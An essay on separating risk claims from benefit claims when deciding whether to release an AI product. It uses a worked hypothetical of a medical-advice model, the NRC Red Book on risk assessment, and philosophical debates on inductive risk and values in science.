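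Sunstein calls this kind of reasoning breakeven analysis. In one of his examples, a new technology costs $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion, and nobody knows which figure in that range is most likely. A ban would be a mistake, because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails when the possible harms include human extinction.

Suppose a library uses AI to decide which shelf each returned book belongs on. The software saves at least £50,000 a year in staff time. The worst it can do is send every book to the wrong shelf, which would cost £20,000 to put right. Even if that happened every year, the library would be at least £30,000 a year better off, provided that the £20,000 covers all the extra work.

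The library still needs most of a risk claim. Somebody has to list what can go wrong and work out the largest total loss, including the loss if the same mistake occurs thousands of times, but they don't need the probabilities. The ambulance system would not qualify, because a fault that sent every ambulance to the same address could kill more than the forty people a year it saves. A general-purpose model that anyone can use would not qualify either, because nobody can set an upper limit on the total harm its users might do with it.

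The library can lose at most £20,000 because the software can only change where some books are. If the library later lets the software pay suppliers, that limit no longer holds, and somebody has to estimate the risk before the library can claim a net benefit.

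## Rules that keep the two claims apart

The library could skip the probabilities because it knew the most it could lose, but a company whose AI gives medical advice needs them because a wrong answer may kill someone.

Suppose a company has a model that would answer 10 million medical questions a month. Doctors read 100,000 of its answers and find 20 dangerous ones, meaning that someone who followed the advice could die or be seriously injured. In a memo recommending release, the product manager tells the chief executive that the model gives dangerous advice in only 0.02% of answers and "helps far more people than it harms, so it is safe".

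She would have written a different memo if she had followed these eight rules. Drug regulators, engineers and research ethicists already follow most of them in some form.

| Rule | Error it prevents | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the risk claim first, without mentioning benefits | Praise for the product lowers people's estimates of its risk | They write the risk section last and move it to the front |
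| Fix the acceptance criterion before testing | The company adjusts the limit to fit the result | It runs private tests, then announces a limit the product already meets |
| Strike out every sentence about benefits and check that the risk conclusion still stands | Benefits fill a gap in the evidence about failures | The author uses words like "proportionate", which assume the benefits without naming them |
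| Report the absolute risk before any comparison | A worse rival makes a dangerous product look safe | The author gives the absolute risk only as a tiny percentage |
| Hold benefits to the same standard of evidence as harms | The company sets hoped-for benefits against proven harms | It demands proof of harm that nobody could supply |
| Name who bears the risk and who gets the benefit | People overlook a group that is worse off because the total looks good | The author chooses groups so broad that the differences average out |
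| Have different people assess the risk and make the decision | Someone who wants the release also estimates its risk | The decision-maker picks the assessors or sets their bonuses |
| Say what finding would reverse the decision | The company explains away every later failure | It names a finding that nobody is looking for |

A company can follow all eight rules and still release a risky product that does a lot of good, but whoever approves the release will know the risk.

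### The risk claim

The manager starts again and leaves out the model's benefits. If 0.02% of its 10 million monthly answers are dangerous, the model will give 2,000 dangerous answers a month. She asks the doctors to group the 20 dangerous answers they found by failure mode, and to estimate how many people would be seriously harmed by following each kind of advice.

| Failure mode | Found in 100,000 answers | Expected per month | Estimated serious injuries and deaths per month |
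|---|---|---|---|
| Tells someone with emergency symptoms to wait | 9 | 900 | 45 |
| Recommends too high a dose | 6 | 600 | 12 |
| Overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines | 4 | 400 | 8 |
| Tells someone to stop an essential medicine suddenly | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 2,000 | 70 |

The last column is the weakest because it relies on the doctors' guess that serious harm would come to 5% of the people advised to wait or to stop a medicine, and to 2% of the others.

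The estimates are also uncertain because they come from a sample. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 1,200 to 3,100 dangerous answers a month. The single answer about stopping a medicine could represent anywhere from 3 to 560 a month. The doctors found no answers that encouraged suicide, but if the model gave 300 of those a month, there would still be a 5% chance that none appeared in the sample.

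Next, the manager strikes out every mention of benefits. In the original memo, this leaves "0.02% of answers are dangerous, so it is safe", which needs a limit to compare the 0.02% with. The new version doesn't mention benefits, so it stays the same. But if the doctors had rated some answers too leniently because they admired the model, the memo wouldn't show it and this test would miss it.

She had also planned to say that the model is "a third safer" than a rival that gives dangerous advice in 0.03% of answers. She can keep the comparison, but it has to come after the figure of 2,000 dangerous answers a month, because readers can't tell from the comparison alone whether the model gives two such answers a month or 2,000.

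### The limit and the safeguard

Before the test, the company's medical board set an acceptance criterion of at most 40 serious injuries and deaths a month. The test result was 70, so the model fails. If the board had set the limit after seeing the result, 75 might have seemed reasonable.

The unit of the limit also matters. At 10 million answers a month, a limit of 40 injuries and deaths a month equals four per million answers. But if the company wrote the limit as four per million and use doubled, the limit would allow 80 a month.

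The company now tries to reduce the risk before anyone cites benefits, as makers of medical devices must. Nearly half the dangerous answers tell people with emergency symptoms to wait, so engineers build a screen that recognises these symptoms and tells people to call an ambulance. In a separate test, the screen catches eight out of nine of these failures. That would cut dangerous answers of this kind from 900 to 100, and the injuries and deaths they cause from 45 to five. Total injuries and deaths would fall to 30, which is within the limit.

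### The benefit claim

The manager based her claim that the model "helps far more people than it harms" on a survey in which 80% of users called their answer helpful. That would be 8 million people a month. But she counted people as helped if they clicked a button, and as harmed only if doctors expected death or serious injury.

To measure benefits and harms by the same standard, she should count the people who avoid death or serious injury because of the model. Suppose a follow-up study puts this at 100 a month, mostly people whom the model persuaded to see a doctor. Without the screen, the comparison is then 100 people saved against 70 harmed, a much smaller advantage than 8 million against 70. If the true number of dangerous answers is 3,100, with the same mix of failures, about 108 people are harmed and the advantage is gone. The memo can say on a separate line that millions of others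 still get quick answers to minor questions.

The company could instead make the comparison look better by requiring stronger evidence of harm. If it counted only deaths that a coroner had blamed on the model, it might report none for years.

The manager also has to find out who these people are. Only 5% of the questions are in languages other than English, but those questions received six of the nine answers telling people to wait. All the other dangerous answers were in English. Suppose the benefits are proportional to the number of questions, and the screen works equally well in every language.

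| Language of the question | Harmed per month without the screen | Harmed per month with the screen | Saved per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40 | 27 | 95 |
| Other languages | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Without the screen, the model harms six times as many people as it saves among those who ask in languages other than English. If the screen worked only in English, the total harmed would be 57, above the board's limit. These figures are rough because they depend on six answers, but they are a good reason to test the screen in other languages before relying on it.

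The screen will also send some healthy people to hospital. Other patients may then wait longer, including some who have never used the model.

### The new memo

The company has tested the screen only in English. The new memo therefore reads:

1. **Risk claim.** If we release the model in English with the emergency screen, we expect about 1,100 dangerous answers a month, leading to about 27 serious injuries or deaths. The main causes are wrong doses and missed combinations of medicines. The estimate of injuries relies on doctors' guesses and could be far off.
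2. **Benefit claim.** We expect about 95 people a month to avoid serious injury or death because of the model. This comes from one follow-up study.
3. **Comparison.** If we release nothing, we cause none of the 27 injuries and prevent none of the 95. If we release the model in every language without the screen, we harm 70 people and save 100, and people who don't use English are worse off.
4. **Decision.** The risk is within the medical board's limit of 40. The chief executive approves release in English with the screen, and will consider other languages after tests. Doctors will read 100,000 new answers every month, and we will switch the model off if 20 or more are dangerous.

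The company can make the finding that would reverse the decision. A promise to "stop if we learn of serious harm to users" would sound stricter, but the company might never learn that a user died at home after bad advice.

The first memo was right that the model would help more people than it harmed, even by the stricter count of 100 against 70. But the chief executive could not have learned from it that one cheap safeguard would prevent more than half of the injuries, or that some users would be better off without the model. She might have approved a release with a net benefit when a much better release was available.

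### The Red Book

In the new memo, the doctors estimate the risk, the medical board sets the limit and the chief executive decides. American regulators argued about this kind of separation in the early 1980s, after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress asked for a study of whether to take risk assessment away from the agencies that made the decisions.

The first recommendation in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, is that agencies keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. If people see that the cost or politics of regulating a chemical has influenced the science, they stop trusting the assessment, and the decision may lose its legitimacy. The committee thought even the appearance of such influence could do this damage.

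It recommended several safeguards:

- The agency writes a detailed risk assessment and makes it public before deciding whether to regulate.
- Independent scientists review the assessment before the agency announces what it plans to do, because agencies listen less to criticism afterwards.
- Reviewers may not work for the agency. They also may not review a substance if they or their employers have a substantial interest in it or have taken a public position on its risks.
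- Agencies follow common guidelines for filling gaps in the evidence.

The same procedure covers important decisions *not* to regulate, which can also do harm.

But the committee advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that separating the staff kept policy from influencing the science. It also worried that assessors who never spoke to decision-makers would not know which options to assess, and that decision-makers would not learn how uncertain the results were.

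This weakens the case for the rule about different people, at least if it means putting them in different organisations. However, the committee studied government agencies, which don't earn money from the chemicals they regulate. An AI company's assessors face a pressure that the agencies' scientists did not, because the company earns money from the models they assess. That is a reason for companies to use outside reviewers, as the committee recommended for agencies, even if their own staff make the first assessment.

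The Environmental Protection Agency adopted the Red Book's approach, but by the 2000s its assessments had become very slow. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), some major ones took more than ten years. The agency had been assessing the solvent trichloroethylene since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010.

The National Research Council's 2009 committee kept the conceptual distinction but changed where the process begins. Traditionally, assessors hear of a possible hazard and ask how likely and how harmful it is. The committee wanted officials to first ask what they could do about the hazard, and assessors to then estimate the risk under each option, including doing nothing. It rejected the idea that assessors should know nothing about the decision as a misinterpretation of the Red Book. The officials' preferences must still not influence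 the estimates.

This seems right, and it limits what "write the risk claim first" can mean. If the doctors had not known that engineers could build a screen, they would have assessed only the original model, and the chief executive would have had to choose between releasing it and abandoning it. The doctors need to know the options, but not how much money each would make or how many people it would help.

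### Can a risk claim be free of values?

Some philosophers would say that the doctors can't keep values out of their estimates even if they know nothing about the benefits. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives a short argument:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
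4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Therefore, scientists make value judgments as part of their scientific work.

We should want much stronger evidence to conclude that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

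Rudner answers the objection that scientists can just report the probability and let somebody else decide what to do. He argues that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. His answer is incomplete, because the scientist could report a range instead, though she would still have to decide how wide to make it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but defends a stronger version of it for scientists who advise governments.

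Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, shows that the problem starts well before anyone reports a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave rats the toxic pollutant dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the female rats' slides in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three evaluations of the same slides produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some slides, so they took a majority vote.

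A pathologist who counts every doubtful case as cancer protects the public but may cause unnecessary regulation, while counting none of them makes unnecessary regulation less likely but protects the public less. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved this, because the higher doses caused liver damage that the pathologists could see. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse.

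The company's doctors face a similar choice. Suppose they disagreed about another 15 answers and left them out of the count. Including them would raise the estimate for the original model from 2,000 dangerous answers a month to 3,500.

The rule for switching the model off involves the same kind of choice. If the English version works as expected, the doctors will find about 12 dangerous answers in each monthly sample. The company could choose either of these triggers:

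| Switch off if the doctors find | Chance of switching off in a month when nothing has changed | Chance of missing a doubling of the danger that month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 2% | 18% |
| 16 or more | 16% | 3% |

Which trigger is better depends on how bad it is to switch off a good model for no reason, compared with leaving a dangerous one running for another month, so we can't choose between them from statistics alone.

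Switching off a good model is bad because people lose its benefits. So if scientists have to consider the harm from both kinds of mistake, benefits seem to belong in the risk assessment, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep them out of risk claims.

Part of the reply comes from Douglas's own distinction between a direct role for values, in which they count for or against a choice by themselves, and an indirect role, in which they help decide how much evidence to require. Values can't serve as evidence for a factual claim. She agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel that "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is a bad argument. The company can debate how sure its doctors should be before they call an answer dangerous, but it can't use the lives the model saves elsewhere as evidence that the 15 disputed answers are harmless.

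A doctor who loves the model could still abuse this by deciding every disputed case in its favour and saying that she was considering the harm a false alarm would do. The company can do two things about this.

The first rule is to state the judgment and its effect. The memo can give both figures, 2,000 and 3,500, and explain that the difference comes from the 15 disputed answers. The chief executive can then decide how cautious to be. Rudner would probably approve, since he thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make.

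The second rule is to settle the convention for filling gaps in the evidence before anyone tests the model. The Red Book's guidelines, now called defaults, do this for chemicals. The National Research Council acknowledges that choosing a default involves policy as well as science. A medical board might decide that doctors must count every disputed answer as dangerous, for all products. It could consider how useful medical software generally is when choosing that convention, but it would not be relaxing the convention for one model because it looked promising. Anyone who disliked the convention could object to it openly.

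These conventions can have large effects. Douglas reports that countries that assumed dioxin was harmless below some dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. A reader who saw only the final limits might have thought the countries had different evidence.

No company could list every judgment, because doctors who read 100,000 answers make thousands of small ones. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that no formal method can settle some of the trade-offs in science. They are replying to Brian MacGillivray, who denies that the argument from inductive risk applies to risk assessment. They seem to be right about the trade-offs, so some value judgments will remain in any risk claim. But the company can keep the product's benefits from influencing many of these judgments by withholding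 the user survey and the sales forecast from the doctors until they finish grading.
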